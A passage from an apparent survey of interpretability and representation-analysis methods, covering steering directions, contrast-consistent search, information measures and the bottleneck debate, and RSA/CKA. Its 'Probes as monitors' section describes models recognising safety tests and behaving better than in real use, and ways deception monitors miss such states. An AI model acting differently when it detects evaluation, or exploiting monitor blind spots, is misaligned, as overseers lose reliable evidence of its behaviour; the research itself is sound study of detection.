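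They tested the directions by trying to make models treat false statements as true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treated false statements as true with the same confidence as true ones. They learned the directions from statements about cities and tested them on translations of Spanish words. In a 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of means scored 0.77 and the probe 0.13, although both classified the statements about equally well. In a 70-billion-parameter model the advantage was much smaller, with the difference of means at 0.58 and the probe at 0.55.

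Marks and Tegmark also computed a difference of means from likely and unlikely text that contained no facts. It was a poor classifier of truth, but it scored 0.70 as a steering direction in the smaller model, a result they could not explain. Steering can therefore succeed along a direction that does not specifically represent truth.

Neither Li and colleagues nor Marks and Tegmark cite Haufe, whose prize-winning paper had appeared about ten years earlier but was read mostly by neuroscientists. Li and colleagues connect the difference of means to a standard operation in deep learning, and Marks and Tegmark cite Ronald Fisher's 1936 work on classification, so each had another way to reach the idea. No testimony shows whether they knew the neuroscience, so Haufe's paper can only be called an uncited precedent. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) soon confirmed the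 finding, citing Marks and Tegmark for the earlier result. Among the directions it compared, the difference of means had the strongest causal effect on model outputs.

By November 2026 some language model researchers were citing Haufe directly. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, also fixed the weakness in the earlier comparison by adjusting every direction to cause the same disturbance on neutral text. They tested a continuous range of directions:

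$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

When $\lambda$ is small, $w_\lambda$ is close to the best classifier, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches the difference of means. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing was. These combinations covered three models and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. For sentiment, however, an intermediate direction worked 27–56% better for steering than the difference of means, but the gain shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for probing and steering.

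The range of directions may also help explain the result in the title of *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), "Unregularized Probes Favor Intervention-Unfaithful Features". Regularization penalises large weights, which has much the same effect as raising $\lambda$. One of the paper's tests, a form of activation patching, takes a prompt about somebody born in the 1920s and one about somebody born in the 1980s, and swaps their activity along a single direction. If the model uses that direction for birth years, its predicted decade for the first person should move towards the 1980s.

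In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) build directions from averages instead of probe weights, citing Haufe as their reason. They let a model reason step by step, then patched its activations from each step into a run in which it had to answer immediately. Only some patches produced the right answer, and probes could distinguish the successful activations from the failed ones. For each question, they averaged the successful activations, subtracted half the average of the failed ones, and turned the model's activation towards the resulting direction before it answered. Average accuracy over 25 tasks rose from 46% to 85% in one model and from 52% to 86% in another.

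The researchers had to know the correct answer to tell which patches had succeeded, so these figures do not mean the method could answer new questions. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, the gain disappeared.

A direction that can be used to decode a variable from a model's activity may still be useless for correcting the model's errors. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied kinds of failure in models answering medical questions. Probe weights and directions built from contrasting examples identified the kind of failure about equally well (51.2% and 51.5%), but they pointed in different directions. Steering along fixed directions did not correct the failures.

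### Contrast-consistent search

To train an ordinary probe for truth, researchers need examples whose truth they already know, which is a problem if they want to check a model on questions that people cannot answer. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues published *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), a method that doesn't require known answers. They turned each question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no. One of the two must be true, but researchers don't need to know which to train the probe.

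Let $p(x^+)$ and $p(x^-)$ be the probe's outputs for the two statements. CCS looks for the direction that minimises the average of

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. A probe that always gave 0.5 would make this term zero, so the second term penalises uncertain outputs. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

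Critics soon complained that the authors had ignored earlier work. One commentator on an AI safety forum pointed out that the paper calls its classifier a probe but does not discuss the literature on probing, where others had already trained probes without labels. That work is a precedent for the general idea, though not for this formula. He also objected to the word "unsupervised", because somebody has to construct the pairs. The complaint about citations was part of a wider grievance. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, who joked in 2023 that it was again the time of year "when we reinvent probing".

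A more serious problem is that the formula is not specific to truth. Any property that one statement in each pair has and the other lacks, such as agreeing with what most people believe, can score just as well. Swapping the "true" and "false" labels also leaves the score unchanged, so Li and colleagues had to use labelled answers to decide which way the CCS direction pointed.

In later tests, CCS did worse than the difference of means. When Li and colleagues steered LLaMA-7B with the CCS direction, the model scored 33.4%, compared with 31.2% for a random direction and 42.3% for the difference of means. Marks and Tegmark report that CCS probes sometimes fail on new kinds of statement, and suggest that the probes may find features that only correlate with truth in the training data. In their experiments on the 13-billion-parameter model, using statements about cities and their negations, CCS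 scored 0.31 for making the model treat false statements as true, compared with 0.33 for an ordinary probe and 0.85 for the difference of means. The gap was smaller in the larger model, where CCS scored 0.55 and the difference of means scored 0.81.

### Probes as monitors

Safety researchers also use probes to detect states that a model's output might not reveal. For example, a model may recognise a safety test and behave better than it would in real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds probes for this recognition with a method published in 2025. Each of sixteen pairs of prompts describes one task twice, as a test and as ordinary use, and the probe is the direction that separates the two versions. The same contrast also gives a direction for steering the model.

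A probe's results can depend on which token and which layer it reads. In five of the six models, a probe on the last token of the prompt separated the two versions best in the middle or later layers. In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, it worked only in the first few layers and was close to chance in the rest. A monitor reading that token in a later layer of Nemotron3-49B would have found almost nothing, which would have been weak evidence that the model could not tell a test from real use.

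The two uses need different directions, as Haufe and colleagues explained in their original paper. A surgeon needs to know where a signal comes from, while the designer of a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate through brain activity needs only accurate decoding. A monitor resembles the device, so its designer can use whatever weights classify best. But the problem with the apples still applies. If a deception monitor has learned a style of wording that accompanied deception in its training examples, rather than deception itself, it will fail when the wording changes.

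Sadeghi and Becker tried using a probe to decide when to steer a model. They asked three models questions about little-known facts and steered them towards answering "I don't know". This raised the share of such answers by 18–44 percentage points on questions where a model's wrong answers varied between attempts, but by only 2–5 points where it kept giving the same wrong answer. Steering on every question also made the models decline some that they would have answered correctly. When a probe chose which questions to steer on, the models gave more of those correct answers, but only one of the three kept enough of the benefit to pass the test the researchers had set in advance.

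## Information measures: mutual information, redundancy and synergy

A probe's accuracy depends on the probe as well as on the activity it reads. *Mutual information*, from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication (1948), does not depend on a probe. It measures, in bits, how much an ideal reader's uncertainty about a variable could be reduced by the activity. Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, reports that psychologists and neurophysiologists began using Shannon's ideas almost immediately, and that these ideas became dramatically more popular for analyzing neural data in the 1990s. In those years neuroscientists learned how inaccurate estimates from limited recordings can be. Machine learning researchers ran into a related problem when they began measuring information in deep networks, and they argued about it for several years.

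### Entropy and mutual information

The *entropy* of a variable measures how uncertain one is about it. If a stimulus *s* takes the value $s_i$ with probability $p(s_i)$, its entropy in bits is

$$H(s) = -\sum_i p(s_i)\log_2 p(s_i)$$

Eight equally likely stimuli have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of them. The mutual information between the stimulus and a neuron's response *r* is the entropy minus the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the response is known:

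$$I(s;r) = H(s) - H(s\mid r)$$

Suppose a neuron fires for four of the eight stimuli and stays silent for the rest. Either response leaves four possible stimuli, or 2 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 bit. The measure is symmetric and is zero only when the two variables are independent.

Two further properties matter for deep networks. Relabelling the responses doesn't change their mutual information with the stimulus, as long as different responses keep different labels. And by the data processing inequality, a later stage that receives only the response can't carry more information about the stimulus than the response does.

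### Why small samples exaggerate information

Experimenters do not know the probabilities in these formulas, so they estimate them from observed frequencies. They divide a neuron's responses into bins, such as ranges of firing rate, and count how often each stimulus occurs with a response in each bin.

With few trials, estimates of mutual information are usually too high. If a neuron ignores the stimulus, the true mutual information is zero. But some responses will still follow some stimuli more often than others by chance, and the formula counts these differences as information. The errors don't cancel out over repeated experiments, because the estimate can never fall below zero.

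The size of the error follows from a simpler one. An entropy calculated from counts tends to be too low. After a single toss, for example, a fair coin seems to involve no uncertainty at all. For a variable with *m* possible values and *N* trials, the shortfall is about $(m-1)/(2N\ln 2)$ bits, a result that goes back to George Miller in 1955. Mutual information equals $H(s)+H(r)-H(s,r)$, where the last term is the entropy of stimulus and response taken as a pair. With *S* stimuli and *R* response bins there are *SR* possible pairs, so the term with the largest shortfall is the one that the formula subtracts. Altogether,

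$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{(SR-1)-(S-1)-(R-1)}{2N\ln 2} = \frac{(S-1)(R-1)}{2N\ln 2}$$

With 8 stimuli, 16 bins and 200 trials, the error is 105/277, or about 0.38 bits, for a neuron that carries no information. Getting it below 0.04 bits would take about 2,000 trials, which is a lot for an animal.

Treves and Panzeri, in *The Upward Bias in Measures of Information Derived from Limited Data Samples* (1995), proposed calculating this bias and subtracting it. A common remedy at the time was to pair the stimuli and responses at random, measure the information that seemed to remain, and subtract a fraction of that. Panzeri and Treves (1996), in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, showed why shuffling can remove too much. Real neurons often never give certain responses to certain stimuli, but shuffled data will contain those combinations anyway.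 If $R_s$ is the number of bins that stimulus *s* can actually reach, the formula becomes

$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{1}{2N\ln 2}\Big[\sum_s R_s - R - (S-1)\Big]$$

In the example, if each stimulus can produce only 4 of the 16 responses, the bracketed term falls from 105 to 9 and the bias falls from 0.38 to 0.03 bits.

The experimenter still has to estimate $R_s$. The correction is too large if $R_s$ counts all the bins and too small if it counts only those that were filled, since more trials might have filled others. Panzeri and Treves chose the value of $R_s$ that would make the expected number of filled bins match the number observed. Using more, narrower bins preserves more information but increases the bias, so Panzeri and Treves advised adding bins until the corrected estimate stopped changing much.

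The formula can also give negative values. If each of eight stimuli always produces a different response, the bracket is 8 − 8 − 7 = −7, and the estimate is too low. Paninski pointed this out to counter earlier claims that the bias is always upward.

Paninski showed that the standard corrections fail when there are about as many bins as trials, and that if bins and trials increase together, collecting more data never eliminates the error. In the most undersampled cases, Miller's correction removes only about 0.7 bits of the error in an entropy estimate. The usual error bars do not reflect this error, because in these conditions the estimates vary little from sample to sample, so repeated experiments agree closely on a wrong value. Paninski also proposed a new estimator with a guaranteed limit on its worst error, and Nemenman, Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck (2003), in *Entropy and information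 in neural spike trains*, applied a Bayesian method to the same problem of small samples.

### The information bottleneck in deep learning

In 1999 Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek described the *information bottleneck*, a way of summarising an input *X* that keeps whatever helps to predict a label *Y* and discards the rest. The best summary *T* minimises

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

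where a larger $\beta$ puts more weight on prediction. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, suggested that the layers of a trained network should approach this optimum. Each layer then becomes a single point on a chart, the *information plane*, with its information about the input on one axis and its information about the label on the other.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked these points during training. Their networks had 12 on-off inputs, which allow 4,096 patterns, and layers that narrowed from 12 units to 2. The units used tanh, an S-shaped function whose output lies between −1 and 1. They divided this range into 30 equal bins to calculate the information, and repeated the experiment with 50 random initializations.

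During the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. Over thousands more passes, they slowly lost information about the input, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called compression. They attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. Once the error is small, the adjustments are mostly noise, and the weights drift at random among settings that perform equally well. They believed that compression largely explained why deep networks perform well on new examples. Because so many different settings work, they also concluded that attempts to interpret single neurons "can be meaningless".

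Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the experiment with the original code and got the same result. The compression stage disappeared when they replaced tanh with the ReLU function, which most networks now use. ReLU outputs zero for a negative total and leaves a positive total unchanged.

A unit with one input *x* and one weight *w* shows why. Suppose *x* takes eight equally likely values (±0.5, ±1, ±1.5 and ±2), and the activation tanh(*wx*) is sorted into 30 bins. Training typically starts with small weights and increases them.

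| Weight | Activations for the four positive inputs | Bins occupied | Information after binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 1 | 0.46, 0.76, 0.91, 0.96 | 8 | 3 bits |
| 10 | all above 0.999 | 2 | 1 bit |

The measured information rises and then falls, as in the original experiment. But the eight activations in each row all differ from one another, so without binning the information is always 3 bits. A ReLU unit has no upper limit for large activations to cluster near, so its measured information keeps growing.

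Saxe and colleagues also tested whether randomness in training causes compression and whether compression helps networks do well on new examples. Networks trained on the full dataset at every step, with no randomness, compressed just as much. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed but overfitted, while some linear and ReLU networks did well on new examples without compressing. In one experiment, only 30 of the 100 inputs mattered to the task. The network lost information about the other 70, but this happened while it was learning the task, and its total information about the input didn't fall. In the 2019 journal version of the paper, Saxe and colleagues trace all three original claims to assumptions researchers made to get a finite number from a deterministic network.

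### What binning measures in a deterministic network

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, made that last problem precise. In a deterministic network with a smooth, strictly increasing activation function such as tanh, two different inputs almost never produce exactly the same activations, so the activations identify the input. The mutual information is therefore infinite if the inputs are continuous. If they come from a finite set, it equals their entropy, which for 4,096 equally likely patterns is 12 bits in every layer throughout training. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins narrower, the measured curves flattened towards this constant. The rise and fall that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had plotted therefore could not have been a change in mutual information.

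Binned information does measure how tightly the activations cluster, since it is low when many inputs land in a few bins. To study this clustering, Goldfeld and colleagues added a little random noise to every unit, during both training and measurement. Noise makes nearby activations hard to tell apart, and the mutual information becomes finite. In the noisy tanh network, information about the input fell when the activations for inputs of the same class clustered together. Constraining the weights to prevent this clustering also removed the compression, and accuracy on new examples was slightly higher (98% against 97%). In the unconstrained network, the test error started to rise late in training while two of the layers were still compressing.

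Goldfeld and colleagues disagreed with Saxe and colleagues on one point, arguing that units without upper and lower limits can also cluster their inputs. They showed compression in a linear network and in a tiny network with a variant of ReLU. Chelombiev and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, used bins that adjusted to the spread of the activations at each stage of training, and likewise found that fixed bins underestimate compression in ReLU networks.

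These methods are hard to extend to large networks. In a network for recognising handwritten digits, Goldfeld and colleagues found that nearly all of the 10,000 test images fell into their own unique combination of bins, even with only two bins per unit, so the binned measure stayed close to its maximum. Guaranteeing that their own estimator's error stayed within 10% of the scale of one plot would have required 4 billion samples, but in practice the results stopped changing at about 4 million.

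Bernhard Geiger's 2020 review of 20 such studies, *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, supports the geometric reading. (He is not the Atticus Geiger who developed causal abstraction.) The studies reached different conclusions about whether networks compress, partly because they used different estimators, whose results are not directly comparable. Shrinking or clustering of activations could explain most of the compression they reported. Geiger found the evidence against compression causing good performance on new examples more convincing than the evidence for it.

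Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters first gained information about its outputs and then lost information about its inputs, approaching the theoretical optimum. Smaller models completed the first stage but stayed further from the optimum. *What do your logits know?* (2026) argues that this pattern may not hold generally, because training isn't guaranteed to reach the optimum and a transformer's residual stream tends to preserve information. A transformer's activations are also a deterministic function of its input, so a measured loss of information has to be interpreted in light of the estimator used.

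### How much neuroscience had anticipated

Panzeri and Treves had described part of the difficulty in 1996. They warned that if experimenters do not group continuous responses, almost every response will be unique and will seem to identify its stimulus, so the calculated information will just equal the entropy of the stimuli. Goldfeld and colleagues' constant of 12 bits is this entropy. Panzeri and Treves also stressed that the result depends on the number of bins, and wrote of the "psychological difficulty" of accepting quantities that are "always relative to the procedures used to measure them".

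The problem had a different cause, however. Neurons are noisy, so the mutual information has a finite true value, and more trials with finer bins bring the estimate closer to it. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby used all 4,096 patterns, so they had no sampling error for Panzeri and Treves's formula to correct. Finer bins would have brought their estimate closer to the true value too, but that value was a useless constant. The proof of this, the link with clustering and the experiments on how compression affects a network were all new.

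Researchers on both sides of the dispute knew some of the related literature, so ignorance of neuroscience does not explain the original mistake. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby worked at a centre for brain sciences in Jerusalem, and they recommend Paninski's paper as an overview of estimation methods. They also discuss why mutual information needs noise to be informative in deterministic systems, although they added noise to the task's labels and not to the network's units. Bialek, who helped to invent the information bottleneck, also co-wrote the 2003 work on spike trains. The work of Panzeri and Treves is a precedent for what Saxe and colleagues say about the choice of bins, but Saxe and colleagues cite neither that work nor Paninski's. They do cite a 1981 paper by Simon Laughlin, on how a neuron can make the best use of its limited range of responses, when they explain that binning acts like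 added noise.

### Usable information

Mutual information measures how much information one variable contains about another, however hard that information is to extract. An encrypted message contains full information about the original text, but someone without the key can't use it. The later layers of a network are also limited in what they can decode, so mutual information can miss most of what the earlier layers achieve.

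In 2020 Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed a measure that takes the reader into account. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, set it out as follows. Choose a family of predictors, such as all linear ones. Let $L_Z$ be the lowest average loss that any member of the family can achieve when it predicts the label *Y* from the representation *Z*, and $L_0$ the lowest loss without seeing *Z*. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The *usable information* is the difference:

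$$I_{\text{usable}} = L_0 - L_Z$$

Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if the family contains every possible predictor, but it can differ if the family is restricted. Suppose two units are each on or off at random, and the label is 1 when exactly one of them is on (exclusive or, XOR). Together the units determine the label, so they carry 1 bit of mutual information about it. A linear predictor can do no better than guess, so the linearly usable information is zero. If the next layer has a unit that computes XOR, the usable information rises to 1 bit, even though mutual information cannot rise, by the data processing inequality. Usable information can therefore measure how much a layer helps later predictors. It also gives linear probes a clear interpretation, since a probe's loss on new data estimates $L_Z$.

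The choice of family affects the result much as the choice of bins did, but the family is part of the definition, so readers can see and dispute the choice.

Neuroscientists had tried something similar. Panzeri and Treves describe a 1992 method by John Hertz and colleagues, who trained a small neural network to estimate the probability of each stimulus from a neuron's response, then calculated the information from those probabilities. Panzeri and Treves objected that nobody could tell how the result related to the true value. In a later application, more detailed descriptions of the responses sometimes seemed to carry less information than cruder ones. Hertz's group used the network to estimate Shannon information, whereas Xu and colleagues defined a measure that depends on the predictor.

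Almudévar and Ortega apply the measure to *model stitching*, in which researchers join the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained connection. They prove that the combined network's loss exceeds the second network's by the amount of usable information about the task that is in the second network's representation but not in the first's. Successful stitching in one direction is not enough to show that two representations are equivalent. Any layer can be stitched to the one after it, since the network already contains the connection, but the reverse may fail because the later layer has discarded information.

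### Redundancy and synergy

The XOR example also shows that information can belong to a group of units without belonging to any of its members. The psychologist William McGill published a measure of this in 1954, now called *interaction information*. For two units *A* and *B* and a label *Y*, it compares what the pair carries with what the units carry separately:

$$I(Y;A,B) - I(Y;A) - I(Y;B)$$

The measure takes the information the pair of units carries about the label and subtracts the information each unit carries alone. A negative value indicates redundancy and a positive one synergy, though some writers reverse the sign. If both units are copies of a 1-bit label, each carries 1 bit and so does the pair, which gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If the label is the XOR of the two units, each unit alone carries nothing and the pair carries 1 bit, which gives +1.

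For two units, this is the same formula as the interaction term Fakhar and Hilgetag used alongside the Shapley value, except that it uses information instead of the network's performance. The two measures can still give different results for a real network, because a pair of units may carry information that the network never uses.

In 2000 Naama Brenner and colleagues applied the comparison to successive spikes of a motion-sensitive neuron in the fly, and found that two spikes close together carried far more than twice the information of one. Such measurements are especially vulnerable to small samples, because a pair of responses needs many more bins than a single one. For example, if two neurons have 4 response bins each and neither carries any information about 8 stimuli, estimates from 200 trials will be biased upward by about 0.08 bits for each neuron and 0.38 bits for the pair, so the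 neurons will seem to have 0.23 bits of synergy.

Another weakness of interaction information is that redundancy and synergy cancel. Suppose the label consists of two bits. Both units hold a copy of the first bit, and the second bit is the XOR of two further bits, one in each unit. The redundancy about the first bit then cancels the synergy about the second.

| Example | *A* alone | *B* alone | Both | Interaction information | Redundancy | Synergy |
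|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both together | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, a result of zero hides a full bit of each.

### Partial information decomposition

Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed a way to separate the two in 2010. Their *partial information decomposition* divides what a pair of units carries into four parts, called atoms. One is unique to *A*, one is unique to *B*, one is redundant and one is synergistic:

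$$I(Y;A,B) = U_A + U_B + \text{Red} + \text{Syn}$$
$$I(Y;A) = U_A + \text{Red}, \qquad I(Y;B) = U_B + \text{Red}$$

That makes three equations for four unknowns, so Shannon's theory alone does not determine them. A definition of redundancy must be added, and the other atoms then follow by subtraction. For each value of the label, Williams and Beer's own definition takes the smaller of the amounts of information that the two units provide about it. Critics soon noticed that if *A* and *B* are independent random bits and the label is the pair (*A*, *B*), this definition gives 1 bit of redundancy, although the units share no information. Researchers have proposed many alternatives, drawing on decision theory, game theory and gambling theory, but have not agreed on one.

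Williams and Beer came to the problem from artificial life. They used information theory to analyse a simulated agent evolved to compare the sizes of two objects, presented one after the other. They traced how information about each object moved through the agent and combined into a decision.

The decomposition becomes unmanageable as the number of units grows. Three units already allow atoms such as "information available from *C* alone, or from *A* and *B* together". Five units have 7,579 atoms, and six have more than 7.8 million, as Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, point out. They therefore condensed the atoms into one number, the average number of units one has to observe at once to get at a piece of information:

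$$C = \frac{1}{I}\sum_\alpha m_\alpha\, \Pi_\alpha$$

Here $\Pi_\alpha$ is the size of atom $\alpha$ in bits, $m_\alpha$ is the smallest number of units that reveals it, and *I* is the total information. The copied bit has a complexity of 1, and XOR has a complexity of 2. The combined example has 1 bit of each kind, so its complexity is 1.5.

To avoid the problem behind the bottleneck dispute, Ehrlich and colleagues trained networks whose activations could take only a few values. This made the coarseness part of the network and the mutual information well defined. On handwritten digits and small colour photographs, complexity decreased from one hidden layer to the next and during training, as information about the label became easier to find in small groups of units. In 2017, Tax and colleagues had studied pairs of units in generative networks and found that more of the information became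 unique to single units late in training.

These results fit the common finding that linear probes do better in later layers. A decomposition, like a probe, does not show whether the network relies on the information being measured. For larger layers, Ehrlich and colleagues had to sample units or treat groups of units as single sources.

### Measuring the direction of influence

Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it can't show whether one unit influences another or the other way round. Researchers in several fields dealt with this by using time. In 1969 the economist Clive Granger, building on an idea of Norbert Wiener's, proposed that *x* influences *y* if the past of *x* improves predictions of *y* beyond what the past of *y* already allows. To test for *Granger causality*, one fits two linear regressions and compares the variance of their errors:

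$$F_{x\to y} = \ln\frac{\sigma^2(\text{using the past of } y)}{\sigma^2(\text{using the pasts of } y \text{ and } x)}$$

In 2000 the physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced *transfer entropy*, which makes the same comparison with entropies:

$$T_{x\to y} = H(y_t \mid \text{past of } y) - H(y_t \mid \text{pasts of } y \text{ and } x)$$

Communication engineers had their own version, *directed information*, which James Massey defined in 1990 for channels with feedback. It sums a quantity similar to transfer entropy over a whole sequence, but includes the present value of *x* as well as its past. It therefore exceeds the sum of the transfer entropies by the information *x* and *y* share at the same instant.

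Lionel Barnett, Adam Barrett and Anil Seth proved in 2009 that Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent when the variables are Gaussian, meaning that they jointly follow bell-shaped distributions. The core of the argument is short. A Gaussian variable with variance $\sigma^2$ has an entropy of $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\,\sigma^2)$, measured with natural logarithms. In the difference between two such entropies the constants cancel, leaving

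$$T_{x\to y} = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{\sigma^2(\text{using the past of } y)}{\sigma^2(\text{using the pasts of } y \text{ and } x)} = \tfrac12 F_{x\to y}$$

If knowing the past of *x* halves the variance of the error, *F* is 0.69 and *T* is 0.35, or half a bit.

The proof is useful in practice because estimating transfer entropy requires binning the present of *y* and the pasts of both *x* and *y*, which can cause severe sampling bias. For roughly Gaussian data, two regressions give the same answer from far fewer observations. The measures give different results when the relationship is not linear. If *y* is always the square of the previous value of *x*, and *x* is as often positive as negative, a linear regression finds no influence, while transfer entropy detects it.

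Neither measure can establish a cause in the way that lesions or patching can. A third unit that drives *x* first and *y* a moment later will produce transfer entropy from *x* to *y* even if the two are not connected. The result also depends on the choice of delay. In Candadai's example of a simulated network with known wiring, transfer entropy restricted to a delay of one time step missed most of the connections, and a version that allowed longer delays was more successful.

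## Comparing two representations: RSA, CKA and the RV coefficient

Probes and information measures relate a network's activity to another variable, such as the stimulus. Researchers also want to compare two networks, for example a monkey's visual cortex with a person's, or two language models trained from different starting weights. They can't do this unit by unit, because the twelfth unit of one network has no particular counterpart in the other. Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008), in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, point out that a neuron-to-neuron match cannot exist even between two members of the same species, since they have different numbers of neurons.

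The usual solution is to compare how the two networks arrange the same stimuli. If each network responds similarly to a cat and a dog but very differently to a hammer, the two arrange those three stimuli in a similar way, whatever their individual units do. Researchers in at least four fields have turned this idea into a formula. Later researchers often cited earlier ones, so much of this history is borrowing. Even so, the two most popular formulas were used side by side for five years before a 2024 paper explained that they are almost the same.

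### Similarities between similarities

The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman published the idea behind RSA in 1970. They asked people to judge how alike the shapes of American states are, both from the names alone and from the outlines, and the two sets of judgements largely agreed. They proposed that the relations among mental images match the relations among the shapes, so a mental image of Colorado does not have to be rectangular. They called this match a second-order isomorphism. In 1998 Shimon Edelman defended a similar view in "Representation is representation of similarities", and with colleagues applied it to brain scans.

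Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, came to the method through philosophy. Paul Churchland had proposed that a pattern of activation gets its meaning from its position among a network's other patterns. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that nobody could tell whether two networks had the same space of patterns, because their dimensions would differ. Laakso and Cottrell replied that the dimensions do not matter. They measured the distance between the activation patterns for every pair of stimuli in each network and correlated the two lists of distances.

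Laakso and Cottrell tried this on small networks that sorted 627 measurements of coloured samples into five colours. They coded the measurements in four ways and treated each coding as a different "species" with its own sense organs. Networks with the same coding but different starting weights correlated above 0.87, and networks from three of the four species correlated with one another above 0.8. In a second experiment, networks with 3 to 10 hidden units correlated at 0.93 on average when they shared a coding. The fourth coding, which numbered the samples in order, was the exception. Its networks correlated with the others at only about 0.3 in the second experiment, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training.

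Laakso and Cottrell's 1998 paper lists six references, none of them to Shepard and Chipman or Edelman. Laakso and Cottrell may not have seen Edelman's article in time, since it appeared the same year. Shepard and Chipman's 1970 paper is a precedent for the idea of comparing relations. Laakso and Cottrell did cite a 1973 study that mapped people's similarity judgements, so they knew at least some of the psychological research on similarity.

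### Representational similarity analysis

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini gave the method its current name in *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA, 2008). The researcher fills in a table with a row and a column for every stimulus. Each entry gives the dissimilarity between the response patterns to two stimuli, often 1 minus their correlation. Because the rows and columns both stand for stimuli, the researcher can compare tables from different animals, instruments or a computer model.

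The monkey study compared responses to 92 images, using recordings from 674 single neurons in two monkeys and brain scans of four people. All the data came from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. Across the 4,186 pairs of images, the dissimilarities in the two species correlated at 0.49. In both species the responses separated living from non-living things, and faces formed their own tight cluster. These broad categories explain only part of the match, since the correlation was 0.51 among living things alone and 0.20 among non-living ones. Among human faces it was −0.05, though that comparison used only 12 images. To test whether chance could produce the overall match, Kriegeskorte and colleagues shuffled the image labels 10,000 times and recalculated the correlation each time.

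RSA borrows from earlier work, as its inventors have acknowledged. In the monkey study, they credit Shepard and Chipman, Edelman, and a 2000 journal article by Laakso and Cottrell. In *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models*, Kriegeskorte (2009) also describes Laakso and Cottrell's work with connectionist networks. RSA added a general framework for comparing brains, behaviour and models, with statistical tests for the comparisons.

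### From the RV coefficient to CKA

Statisticians had a formula for a closely related problem by 1976, when Paul Robert and Yves Escoufier published the RV coefficient. It measures how well two sets of measurements on the same individuals agree. Let *X* be a table with one row per stimulus and one column per unit, in which each column has had its average subtracted, and let *Y* be the same for the second network. Let $S_{xy}$ be the table of covariances between the units of the first network and those of the second. Then

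$$\text{RV} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(S_{xy}S_{yx})}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(S_{xx}^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(S_{yy}^2)}}$$

where tr is the sum of the entries on a table's diagonal. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every unit in one network and every unit in the other.

Machine learning researchers arrived at another version through kernel methods, which work from a table of similarities between examples (the kernel) instead of the examples themselves. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) traces the steps. In 2001 Nello Cristianini and colleagues defined the alignment of two such tables as, in effect, the cosine of the angle between them. In 2012 Corinna Cortes and colleagues centred the tables first, so that every row and column adds up to zero. For centred tables *K* and *L*, this gives centered kernel alignment:

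$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2\,\sum_{ij}L_{ij}^2}}$$

In *linear* CKA, each entry is the inner product of two response patterns, so $K = XX^{\top}$ and $L = YY^{\top}$. With *n* stimuli, the numerator becomes

$$\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij} = \mathrm{tr}(XX^{\top}YY^{\top}) = \mathrm{tr}(X^{\top}YY^{\top}X) = (n-1)^2\,\mathrm{tr}(S_{xy}S_{yx})$$

The same argument applies to the two sums in the denominator, and the factors of $(n-1)^2$ cancel. Linear CKA therefore equals the RV coefficient, even though one formula sums over pairs of stimuli and the other over pairs of units.

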